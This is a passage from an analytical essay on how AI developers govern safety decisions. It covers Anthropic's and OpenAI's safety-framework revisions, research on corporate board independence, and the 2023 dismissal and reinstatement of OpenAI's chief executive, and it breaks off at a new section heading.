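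By August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Because the estimate is so close to the threshold and so uncertain, whoever decides whether it has been crossed can defend either answer.

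On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows for expectations, which is sensible because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time test results show it. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the prospectus described a trend.

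Executives don't always read a threshold in their own favour. Anthropic chose the reading that counted against it at a commercially sensitive moment, perhaps partly because of the legal risk of leaving something important out of a prospectus. Admitting that it had met the threshold was also less damaging than it might have been, because meeting it doesn't oblige the company to stop. Anthropic plans closer monitoring of its own AI development, more security research and more systematic tests of its models' alignment. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

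### OpenAI's 2025 revision and competitor clauses

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The December 2023 version allowed the company to release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, scored "medium" or lower. The new version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that gives leadership more discretion. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of capabilities it had to track. According to Fortune (2025), testing whether a model could spread disinformation went from mandatory to voluntary.

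The most disputed addition was a competitor clause, under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had really changed, and would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI said it needed to respond to shifts among the leading developers. Its leadership makes the decision.

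Critics quoted by Fortune, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the direction of the changes. The Decoder noted that the revision followed reports of much shorter safety reviews at OpenAI.

The conditions are better than nothing, and the duty to announce an adjustment is valuable because it lets outsiders object. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also weaker than it sounds. If one developer's filters stop 99% of dangerous answers and a rival launches with filters that stop 90%, the first can drop to 92% and still be more protective. If the rival has a similar clause and a third company launches at 80%, the rival can drop to 82%, and the first developer can then drop to 84%. Each step satisfies the clause, and each company can truthfully blame somebody else, but the first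 developer's filters now let through 16% of dangerous answers, sixteen times as many as at the start.

Well before 2026, Anthropic had a milder clause of its own, which reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised in that case to press the US government for regulation. Its current policy, version 3.0, gives more weight to what competitors do. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in The Indian Express, summarises it as meaning that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a rival had already released one that was comparable or better.

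### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. The table lists the main change in each version up to May 2026, taken from the company's own log. The last column is an assessment of how each change affected executives' discretion, and Anthropic might well dispute it.

| Version | Main change | Executives' freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Model tests every six months instead of every three | Greater |
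| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; research threshold split into two levels | Smaller |
| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from a security standard | Greater |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped; safety roadmaps and risk reports added | Greater over stopping, smaller over disclosure |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated openly | Little changed |
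| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Smaller |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons threshold revised, with the rules on updates about individual models | Hard to tell |

Version 3.4 followed in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the areas that changed since the previous report, including the rules on redactions and the dates each report covers. Anthropic's log gives reasons for many of the changes, but it does not record how the directors voted when they approved them or whether the trustees had doubts.

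In May 2025, Anthropic made a short amendment to its ASL-3 security standard, which it must meet before releasing models above certain thresholds. The standard is supposed to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. The old text made an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The amendment widened the exception to cover all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and its public notice referred readers to the changelog for details.

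Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the company for weakening the requirement just before it took effect. A skilled employee with legitimate access is very difficult to stop, so excluding such insiders may have been realistic, but this was equally true when Anthropic wrote the original standard. It is hard to see what the company had learned about insiders, rather than about its own readiness, that made the change urgent that week. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, later welcomed the return of protection against insiders in version 3.0.

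Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, made a much bigger change by dropping Anthropic's promise to stop unilaterally. The first policy had stated that Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In Version 3.0, it instead promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk, and it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. An April update stated explicitly that the company could still pause if it thought best.

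Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that passage, along with chief science officer Jared Kaplan's remark that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

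Zvi's main complaint was that people had relied on the old promises in making important decisions, such as whether to work at the company. He read the new document as a statement of plans that Anthropic could change at any time, so everything depended on whether people trusted the company. He still thought the risk reports and the extra points at which the board or the trust could object were worth having. He also cited the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance would have largely failed if the company did not meet the standards it recommends to others.

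The loss of the pledge matters most in the case the delay model describes. Under the old rule, executives who accepted that a model was dangerous and inadequately protected had to stop. Now they can accept both points and still go ahead if they think stopping unilaterally would do no good. They must explain the decision in a risk report, and get two approvals if their argument relies heavily on competitors, but there is no longer a presumption against going ahead.

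### Should a framework change as knowledge does?

Developers defend these revisions by arguing that they could not have anticipated the models of 2026 when they wrote their frameworks in 2023. That defense clearly holds for some of the revisions. Anthropic's first policy required a margin of safety based on a sixfold increase in computing scale. The company later found that its methods couldn't predict a model's abilities with that much confidence, so keeping the requirement would have meant pretending to measure something it could not. OpenAI made a similar point when it began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company's models were reaching thresholds it had first outlined in a text largely dating from 2023.

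That rewrite may well produce stricter rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. A developer that could never amend its rules could not add this requirement. As of early November, OpenAI had not announced a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

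Other amendments fit the defence less well. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six after missing the shorter deadline by three days. It argued that rushed tests are worse, which is plausible, but it learned this from finding its own rule inconvenient. Anthropic published no discovery about insiders to support the May 2025 change.

Version 3.0 is the hardest case to judge. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic learned that not all of its rivals had followed its example and that governments had not made them. This affects how much good a unilateral pause would do, and in the delay model it can reverse the answer even for someone who cares only about society. But it isn't evidence that the models had become less dangerous, and the pledge was meant to withstand competitive pressure. People who joined or trusted Anthropic because of the pledge could reasonably have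 assumed that the company had thought about competitors in 2023.

OpenAI and Anthropic now both argue that all developers should accept the same limits. OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, arguing that a company that holds back alone loses ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for legislation in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A common rule would ease the pressure on an executive close to a launch, but until there is one, the argument also gives each company a reason to wait for the others before limiting itself.

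The timing of an amendment is better evidence of a company's motive than whether it loosens or tightens the rule. A company that changes its biology threshold a year before any model comes near it is probably acting on its view of the biological risk. If it makes the same change after seeing a model's results from tests with volunteers, outsiders can't know whether it was responding to the evidence or to the launch date. A developer could remove much of that doubt by judging every model under the rules in force when its testing began, and applying looser rules only to later models. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains such a rule.

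## Board independence and what research on boards has found

By 2021, independent directors held about 86% of the board seats at large US companies. Stock exchange rules, however, require only that an independent director not work for the company and have none of a fairly short list of ties to it. She may still owe her seat to the chief executive, or lose money if the company delays a model.

### What the stock exchanges test

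Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) both require most of a listed company's directors to be independent, though newly listed companies get extra time to comply, according to Cooley's *Comparison of Nasdaq and NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements* (2024). Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* gives each exchange's definition of independence. On Nasdaq, an independent director can't be an executive or employee, or have a relationship that the board thinks would interfere with her judgement. The NYSE instead requires the board to find that she has no "material relationship" with the company. On both exchanges, directors largely decide whether their fellow directors are independent.

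Some ties automatically prevent a director from counting as independent. Nasdaq excludes anyone who worked for the company in the past three years, or who received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, not counting fees for serving on the board. It also excludes an executive of another business if payments between the two companies exceed the larger of $200,000 and 5% of the recipient's revenue. This test is strict for small firms and very lenient for large ones. An executive at a consultancy with $2 million in revenue fails it if an AI developer on whose board she sits pays her firm $250,000. An executive at a cloud provider with $600 billion in revenue fails only if the developer pays the provider more than $30 billion a year, although the board could still decide that a smaller contract affects her judgement.

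Controlled companies don't need a majority of independent directors, as Latham & Watkins' *Independence Day* notes. They also don't need independent pay and nomination committees, but they do need an independent audit committee. Oddly, Anthropic qualifies for these exemptions because of a trust that has no financial interest in the company.

### Independence from whom

Suppose the company in the biology example has these four directors, all of whom could pass Nasdaq's test:

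| Director | Whom she may favour | Why she can still count as independent | What a delay could cost her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired executive whom the chief executive proposed | Management | The rules do not cover who proposed her | A quarrel with the person who got her the seat |
| Partner in a venture fund that owns 8% of the company | Investors | Owning shares does not disqualify her by itself | Part of the fund's gains |
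| Professor whom the founder can vote off the board | Founders | The rules do not cover who can remove her | Her seat |
| Executive at a large cloud provider | Business partners | Payments are below the 5% limit | Sales of the model to the provider's customers |

The chief executive helped the retired executive onto the board but may have no power to remove her, so she can vote against him if she is willing to seem ungrateful. The founder, by contrast, can dismiss the professor at any time. A developer could make the professor much more independent by protecting her seat, but this would do little for the retired executive, who would need to be chosen without the chief executive's help. Directors are chosen that way less often than they should be. Almost half of the non-executive directors surveyed for a British government review in 2003 had got their seats through personal contacts or friendships.

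Pay has a similar effect to the threat of removal. A director who lives mostly on her board fees has a strong reason to keep the seat, and those fees do not count toward the $120,000 limit. A director who does not need the money can vote more freely.

The effect of directors' shareholdings is harder to assess. Bhagat and Bolton (2013), in *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, proposed the dollar value of directors' shares as a simple measure of good governance. This makes sense if the concern is that directors will let managers waste shareholders' money. But a director with $5 million in shares loses $50,000 if news of a delayed model release cuts the price by 1%, and she is not paid if the delay prevents someone from making a pathogen. Requiring her to hold the shares for ten years would give her more reason to worry about disasters, but only about the part of the damage that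 shareholders bear.

Expertise and independence often conflict. A director who has run trials with volunteers would probably ask to see the confidence interval behind "no statistically significant uplift". However, most people who understand the most advanced AI models have worked for a developer, invested in one or hope to do so. A developer that insists on directors without such ties may end up with directors who rely on management to explain the tests. Direct access to the testers reduces this problem, because even a director with modest technical knowledge can ask them whether they agree with management's summary.

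### Do independent boards get better results?

Researchers have mostly asked whether independent directors make companies more profitable. Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, compared 934 of the largest US companies between 1985 and 1995. They measured independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders, and found that companies with more independent boards did no better on several measures of performance. Enron, which collapsed in 2001, had eleven independent directors on a board of fourteen.

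This correlation calls for caution because Bhagat and Black found that companies with low profits tended to add independent directors. The companies' poor condition could have hidden any benefit from those directors, although Bhagat and Black saw no sign that adding them worked. Bhagat and Bolton later found that independence went with worse operating performance before 2002 and better performance afterwards. A fixed effect of independence on profit can't easily explain both results.

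Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron's collapse. The act required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and the stock exchanges soon required independent majorities on boards. Some companies already complied and others had to change, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used this difference to estimate the effect of adding outside directors because of a rule rather than because of a company's own troubles.

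Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas found that adding outside directors improved performance at companies that outsiders could easily learn about, but worsened it at companies that were hard to learn about. In an early draft of their paper (2007), which covered 2,897 companies, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of outside directors raised the return on assets by 1.6 percentage points in the first group and lowered it by 2.2 points in the second. The average effect was about zero, which may explain why earlier studies had found so little.

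This is some of the best causal evidence on board independence, but it is not as clean as a real experiment. Companies that had to change their boards may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their later profits. Some companies also complied with the rule by reclassifying existing directors as independent instead of appointing new ones, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) explains. The post uses those companies as a comparison group and calls clean evidence on the mandates "limited and contested".

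The finding about information is highly relevant to AI developers, but their safety decisions need a different measure of how easy information is to get. Duchin and his colleagues treated information about a company as easy to get if many analysts followed it, agreed with one another and forecast its earnings accurately. A listed AI developer could do very well on all three measures even if no analyst knew whether its biology filters worked. Its outside directors might then control spending well but struggle to judge whether a model is safe to launch.

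### Why executives may keep a strict board in the dark

The chief executive partly controls how easily directors can get information. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the directors can also monitor him more closely. He therefore has more to fear from sharing information with a more independent board. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be best for shareholders.

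A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the board's advice is worth $10 million to the chief executive, and being overruled costs him $40 million. If he tells a friendly board about a serious problem, it overrules him one time in five. That costs him $8 million on average, less than the advice is worth, so he tells it. A strict board would overrule him half the time, costing him $20 million on average, so he says nothing. Out of ten launches that ought to wait, the friendly board stops two on average, while the strict board stops none because it never hears about the problems.

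If the testers must report directly to the directors, the strict board stops five launches and the friendly one still stops two. A developer could therefore make its board less effective by giving directors more independence but no new source of information. Anthropic's practice of sending its directors the full risk report helps address this problem.

The prospect of advice may also give a chief executive less reason to share information with the board at an AI developer than in the model. A chief executive entering a new industry may badly need advice from a director who knows it. But one who employs hundreds of specialists probably doesn't need the board's views on a biology trial, and so has little to gain by sharing the results, even with directors who are friends.

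The evidence for the model is suggestive. *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, a survey, found that directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors thought they took less part in boardroom discussion than directors whose chief executives often asked them for advice. These are the directors' own perceptions, and chief executives may simply consult directors who talk more.

Companies often keep executives off board committees so that the members can speak freely. But *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* points out that independent directors who spend more of their time in such committees may have fewer chances to question managers. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, found that boards monitored better but gave weaker strategic advice where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. For a safety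 committee, weaker advice may well be acceptable. Losing contact with managers and testers would be more serious, but the committee can avoid this by calling them in and then finishing the meeting without them.

### Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, tried to measure a kind of dependence that the exchange rules miss. They called directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the chief executive took office, on the theory that the chief executive probably had a say in choosing them. Their data covered large, medium and small companies in the main US indices from 1996 to 2010. On average, 47% of directors were co-opted, and 35% were both formally independent and on the board before the chief executive took office.

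"Co-opted Boards" (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) studied the effects of co-option, the share of directors appointed after the chief executive took office. A board that monitors well should be more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results, but a one-standard-deviation rise in co-option weakened this link by about two-thirds. Companies with more co-opted boards also paid their chief executives more, without tying pay more closely to performance, and invested more in physical assets. The usual measure of board independence explained little of this. Co-opted directors who met the formal test of independence behaved much like other co-opted directors.

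The study has limitations. Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and his colleagues counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced. They compared each company with itself over time, which controls for fixed differences between companies, but a successful chief executive might still gain both a longer tenure and a more generous board. To address this, they also used the new exchange rules. Companies without an independent majority often complied by appointing new directors while the existing chief executive was in office, so the reform tended to increase co-option along with formal independence. The results were broadly the same, which supports a causal reading, though less firmly than if the rules had changed co-option alone.

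The number of co-opted directors at US companies has risen since 2002, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025).

Co-option may also affect people outside the company. Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021), in *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, matched data on US boards from 2001 to 2015 with a database of penalties for corporate misconduct. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of co-opted directors was associated with 4.3% more misconduct, equivalent to about $323,000 in extra fines. The link was strongest for environmental and workplace violations. Co-opted directors also attended fewer meetings and proposed fewer agenda items.

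Zaman and his colleagues used the sudden deaths of chief executives as one test of causation. After such a death, every remaining director predates the successor, so co-option falls for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct. The results held up in this test. However, a new chief executive may change the company in other ways, and the data include only violations that regulators caught. The effect is also small, and a fine of $323,000 would be negligible for a developer with billions in quarterly revenue. The finding is useful mainly because it concerns harm to workers and the environment rather than to shareholders.

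Counting every director who joined after the chief executive as co-opted doesn't work well for a company whose founder still runs it, because nearly every director joined after he did. A director chosen by a trust or a nonprofit would count as co-opted even if the chief executive had opposed her. For these developers, it makes more sense to find out who proposed each director and whether the chief executive could have blocked her.

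A director who is independent of the chief executive may still not support a safety framework. Coles and his colleagues would rate highly a board that dismisses a chief executive for poor returns, but that board might be equally quick to dismiss one whose caution led to an unsuccessful quarter. Gordon (2008), a study of how independent directors became common, describes them as part of an economy in which companies aim to maximise shareholder value. Gordon also argues that legal standards can more readily mobilise these directors to improve disclosure and compliance with the law. Such directors might therefore enforce a framework much more firmly if breaking it were illegal than if it were only a promise.

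### Managers protected from takeovers

If shareholder pressure threatens a safety framework, one possible solution is to protect managers from that pressure. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder to finance by delaying certain deals between a company and its acquirer. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used these laws in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* to study how managers behave when they have less to fear from a takeover.

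Their method relied on each law protecting companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. For example, two factories in New York face the same local economy even if one is owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the Delaware company gained protection, so a difference that appears between the factories afterwards is probably due to the law.

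At the protected companies, wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar workers. Managers closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, so the companies did not grow overall. Productivity fell, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1%. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers with more freedom may prefer a quiet life to expanding their companies.

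This is fairly strong causal evidence, because most companies had no part in passing the laws, although some did, such as Greyhound, whose executives practically wrote Arizona's. It also shows that managers will give up profit when shareholders have less power over them, and that other people can benefit. In this case the managers' own staff benefited, and nothing in the results suggests that managers used their freedom to protect people outside the company.

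A quiet life for managers might still improve safety if it meant fewer rushed launches, but competition makes it unlikely at frontier AI companies. Anti-takeover laws seem to have reduced profits mainly in industries with little competition. In competitive industries, managers who relaxed would have lost business even without the threat of a takeover. OpenAI and Anthropic are very well protected from hostile bids, but they still face this pressure because customers can switch to another model in an afternoon.

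### Earnings targets, injuries and public promises

Studies of workplace safety come closer to the decision in the biology example, because they also involve managers weighing a financial target against harm to others. Managers can face intense pressure to hit a target. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2004 by one penny (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, 2017).

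Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury records from individual US workplaces with their parent companies' earnings, using data on 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. They focused on companies that exactly met or just beat analysts' forecasts, because their managers are more likely to have strained to reach the forecast. Rates of injury and illness were 5–15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat the forecast, according to an account by Caskey and Ozel that Metroforensics (2017) reposted. These companies also had heavier workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

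The comparison does not establish causation, since a sudden rush of orders could both bring earnings up to the forecast and exhaust the workers. But pressure to meet the forecast could lead to injuries without anyone intending them, for example if a manager skips some maintenance or asks for one more shift. An AI developer under similar pressure might run a shorter test with fewer volunteers, which is less visible than breaking the framework and may have much the same effect.

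Attention from stock analysts can also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers in the industry belong to unions. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts can count injuries, but many will never see a safeguard fail. They could provide a similar check on an AI developer only if it regularly published comparable test results.

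In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a public statement by the Business Roundtable, a US business lobby, that committed them to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked each company who had approved its decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that replied, 47 said the board had not. Bebchuk and Tallarita reasoned that a chief executive would have consulted the directors about a real change in how the company treated these groups, so the signatories probably didn't expect one.

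In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared signatories with other companies in the same industries and found that the signatories broke environmental and labour rules more often and paid more in penalties. This is some evidence about which companies sign such statements, but it can't show that signing made any of them behave worse.

A safety framework is much more specific than the Roundtable's statement, and a developer can be caught breaking parts of it. Board approval is still a useful sign of how seriously a company takes its promise. By that measure, Anthropic's policy looks stronger than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which leadership can change without a board vote.

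### Protecting directors from dismissal

Several proposals would strengthen independence by making it harder to remove people who say no. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends that AI companies set up independent bodies whose members serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause, which generally means misconduct or neglect. An unpopular vote would not be enough. The professor in the biology example could then block the launch without worrying that the founder would force them out.

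Protecting ordinary directors from removal has a drawback. Delaware law generally lets a company prevent shareholders from removing directors without cause only if the directors serve staggered terms, with some elected each year. Coles and his colleagues cite earlier research that found a weaker link between chief executives' pay and performance at companies with staggered boards. The protection also covers directors who never stand up to management, so fixed terms are most useful after a developer has found a better way to choose its directors.

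They also don't protect a safety committee from the rest of the board. A majority of directors can usually change a committee's members without removing anyone from the board. The professor might keep her board seat but be moved to the pay committee. To prevent this, the company's charter could require consent from an outside body, such as a trust, before anyone changes the safety committee or reduces its powers.

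### Independent staff and money

Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that protecting directors is not enough, because they depend on staff whom the chief executive controls. When Caputo wrote, OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of its Safety Advisory Group, after consulting the board, to one-year terms with no protection from removal. If the group decided that a risk was not serious, it could recommend taking no action.

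Caputo's solution borrows from US agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors have staggered 14-year terms and whose income does not depend on annual votes in Congress. A developer could have its board ratify appointments to the safety team and protect the team's members from dismissal. It could also give the team a dedicated budget that would not shrink if the company's growth slowed.

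This proposal fits the research better than only protecting directors, because it also gives directors information that the chief executive can't easily withhold. It would also help in the biology example. The first trial had only 30 volunteers in each group, which was too few to show much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 17% to 30% with a standard test, the testers would need about 160 people in each group. A safety team with its own budget could run the larger trial months before the launch, without asking permission from the executive whose product it might delay.

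Protected staff can still be wrong or too cautious, and they would be hard to replace. Caputo accepts that the arrangement would slow decisions and divert money from useful products. He also notes that US courts have become less willing to let agencies operate beyond the president's control. A company has more freedom to design such a team, but unlike Congress, it can usually abolish one without passing a law. The team's protection would therefore depend on the strength of the charter, contract or outside body behind it.

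The safety team would also need computing power and access to unreleased models, because money won't help if another department decides when the team can use the models. Staff who own shares would still lose money from a delay, so the fund would make much difference only if it paid them mostly in cash.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can teach AI developers

Yoshino and Lemos base their proposals on their experience as members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched to review content decisions on its platforms. The Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether particular posts stay up and more than 300 non-binding recommendations about Meta's wider policies. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos also want a similar body for AI to have irrevocable funding and to publish the reasons for its decisions.

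The record shows that a large company will accept binding decisions from outsiders, but most of these decisions, such as restoring a post, cost Meta almost nothing. Holding back a new model for eight weeks might cost an AI developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta has also kept control of the rules. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its policy on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily.

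A company can't take back irrevocable funding, but it can decline to give more when the fund runs low. A permanent endowment would solve this if it were large enough to pay for expert staff and computing power as well as members' salaries.

The timing of the Oversight Board's reviews is the hardest part of its design to transfer to AI companies. The board mostly reviews decisions after Meta has made them, and a removed post can be restored with little harm done. A later ruling that an AI company should have waited is of little use if its model has already helped somebody make a pathogen. An outside body would need to see the test results before the launch and have the power to delay it while reviewing them. Executives would reasonably want a deadline, since an open-ended review could become a de facto ban.

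A developer could start with a more modest version, asking an outside body to interpret the framework in advance, using past or invented test results, and to publish binding answers. For example, the body might rule that a rise in the success rate from 17% to 30% counts as "substantial help" unless a larger trial shows otherwise. It could do this without delaying any launch, and an executive with three weeks left would have much less room to decide what "substantial" means.

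## OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints the board

A board's power to block a launch is useful only if those it overrules accept the decision. OpenAI's directors had stronger legal authority than most corporate boards when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who voted to remove him were leaving the board.

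### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. Microsoft and other investors had put billions of dollars into the subsidiary but could not elect directors. The nonprofit's board chose its own members, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive without giving a reason.

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president, who chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023 and the board had not replaced them, so four votes were a majority. Sutskever and the three outside directors cast those votes.

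According to Fan and Nguyen, the board said that after "a deliberative review process" it had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications", but it gave no examples.

In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he disliked.

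In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors at their request. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of it himself. He did not show Altman the memo.

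The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust caused the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the old board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

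Toner's account and the summary conflict less than they seem to. Directors who think the chief executive has misinformed them about safety procedures have good reason to stop trusting him, even if no particular product worries them. But WilmerHale reported to two directors who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI has not published the full report, so the summary isn't conclusive.

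The directors were not applying a safety framework in any of these accounts. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework a month after the dismissal, and the directors were not trying to stop a launch. The episode is a test of whether directors with clear legal authority can keep a costly decision from being reversed.

### The five days

Brockman later said Murati was the only member of management who knew about the dismissal in advance. The board made her interim chief executive on the Friday. It removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay as president, and he resigned the same day.

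By Saturday, the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees, according to press reports that Fan and Nguyen cite. Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. The merger did not happen. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch.

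On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research lab. The same day, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and then resigned. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from a staff of 700. Later press reports put the total above 700 out of about 770. The signatories included Murati, whom the board had promoted three days earlier, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal.

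Many of these employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put a planned sale of staff shares in doubt. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation in a sale earlier that year.

OpenAI announced a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman and Brockman returned the next day. The new board consisted of former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Altman had to accept an investigation and did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

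### Pressure and preparation

The directors could have refused to leave, since no court had overruled them and nobody had outvoted them, but they would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff. The employees' threat to resign was so credible because of Microsoft's offer. They wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, so they could resign together without losing their income. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing and already had a licence to its technology.

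The number of signatures is weaker evidence of what employees thought about Altman. Once most of the staff had signed, anyone who refused risked being left at a company that might collapse. An employee who thought the directors were right could still sensibly sign to protect her job or the share sale. The letter shows how much power the staff had when they acted together, but not how many signed out of loyalty, for money or from fear.

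The board also badly weakened its own position. It told almost nobody in advance, went through two interim chief executives in three days and gave the staff no evidence they could judge. WilmerHale's summary criticises the directors for acting on a short timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, a serious misjudgement for a director about to dismiss a popular founder.

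A better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff. It could have lined up a successor who wanted the job, explained the decision to Microsoft, and published a few of the examples that Toner gave six months later. One episode can't show whether those steps would have been enough, because the board was both under pressure and poorly prepared.

Blocking a model would probably provoke a milder reaction than dismissing Altman did. In the biology example, the chief executive keeps his job, staff have no reason to leave for Microsoft, and the directors can point to a test result. But if the chief executive threatens to resign over the delay, or releases the model anyway, the directors face the same problem as in November 2023. Their final sanction is still dismissal, and people at OpenAI know that the last attempt ended with Altman's reinstatement.

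### Musk's lawsuit

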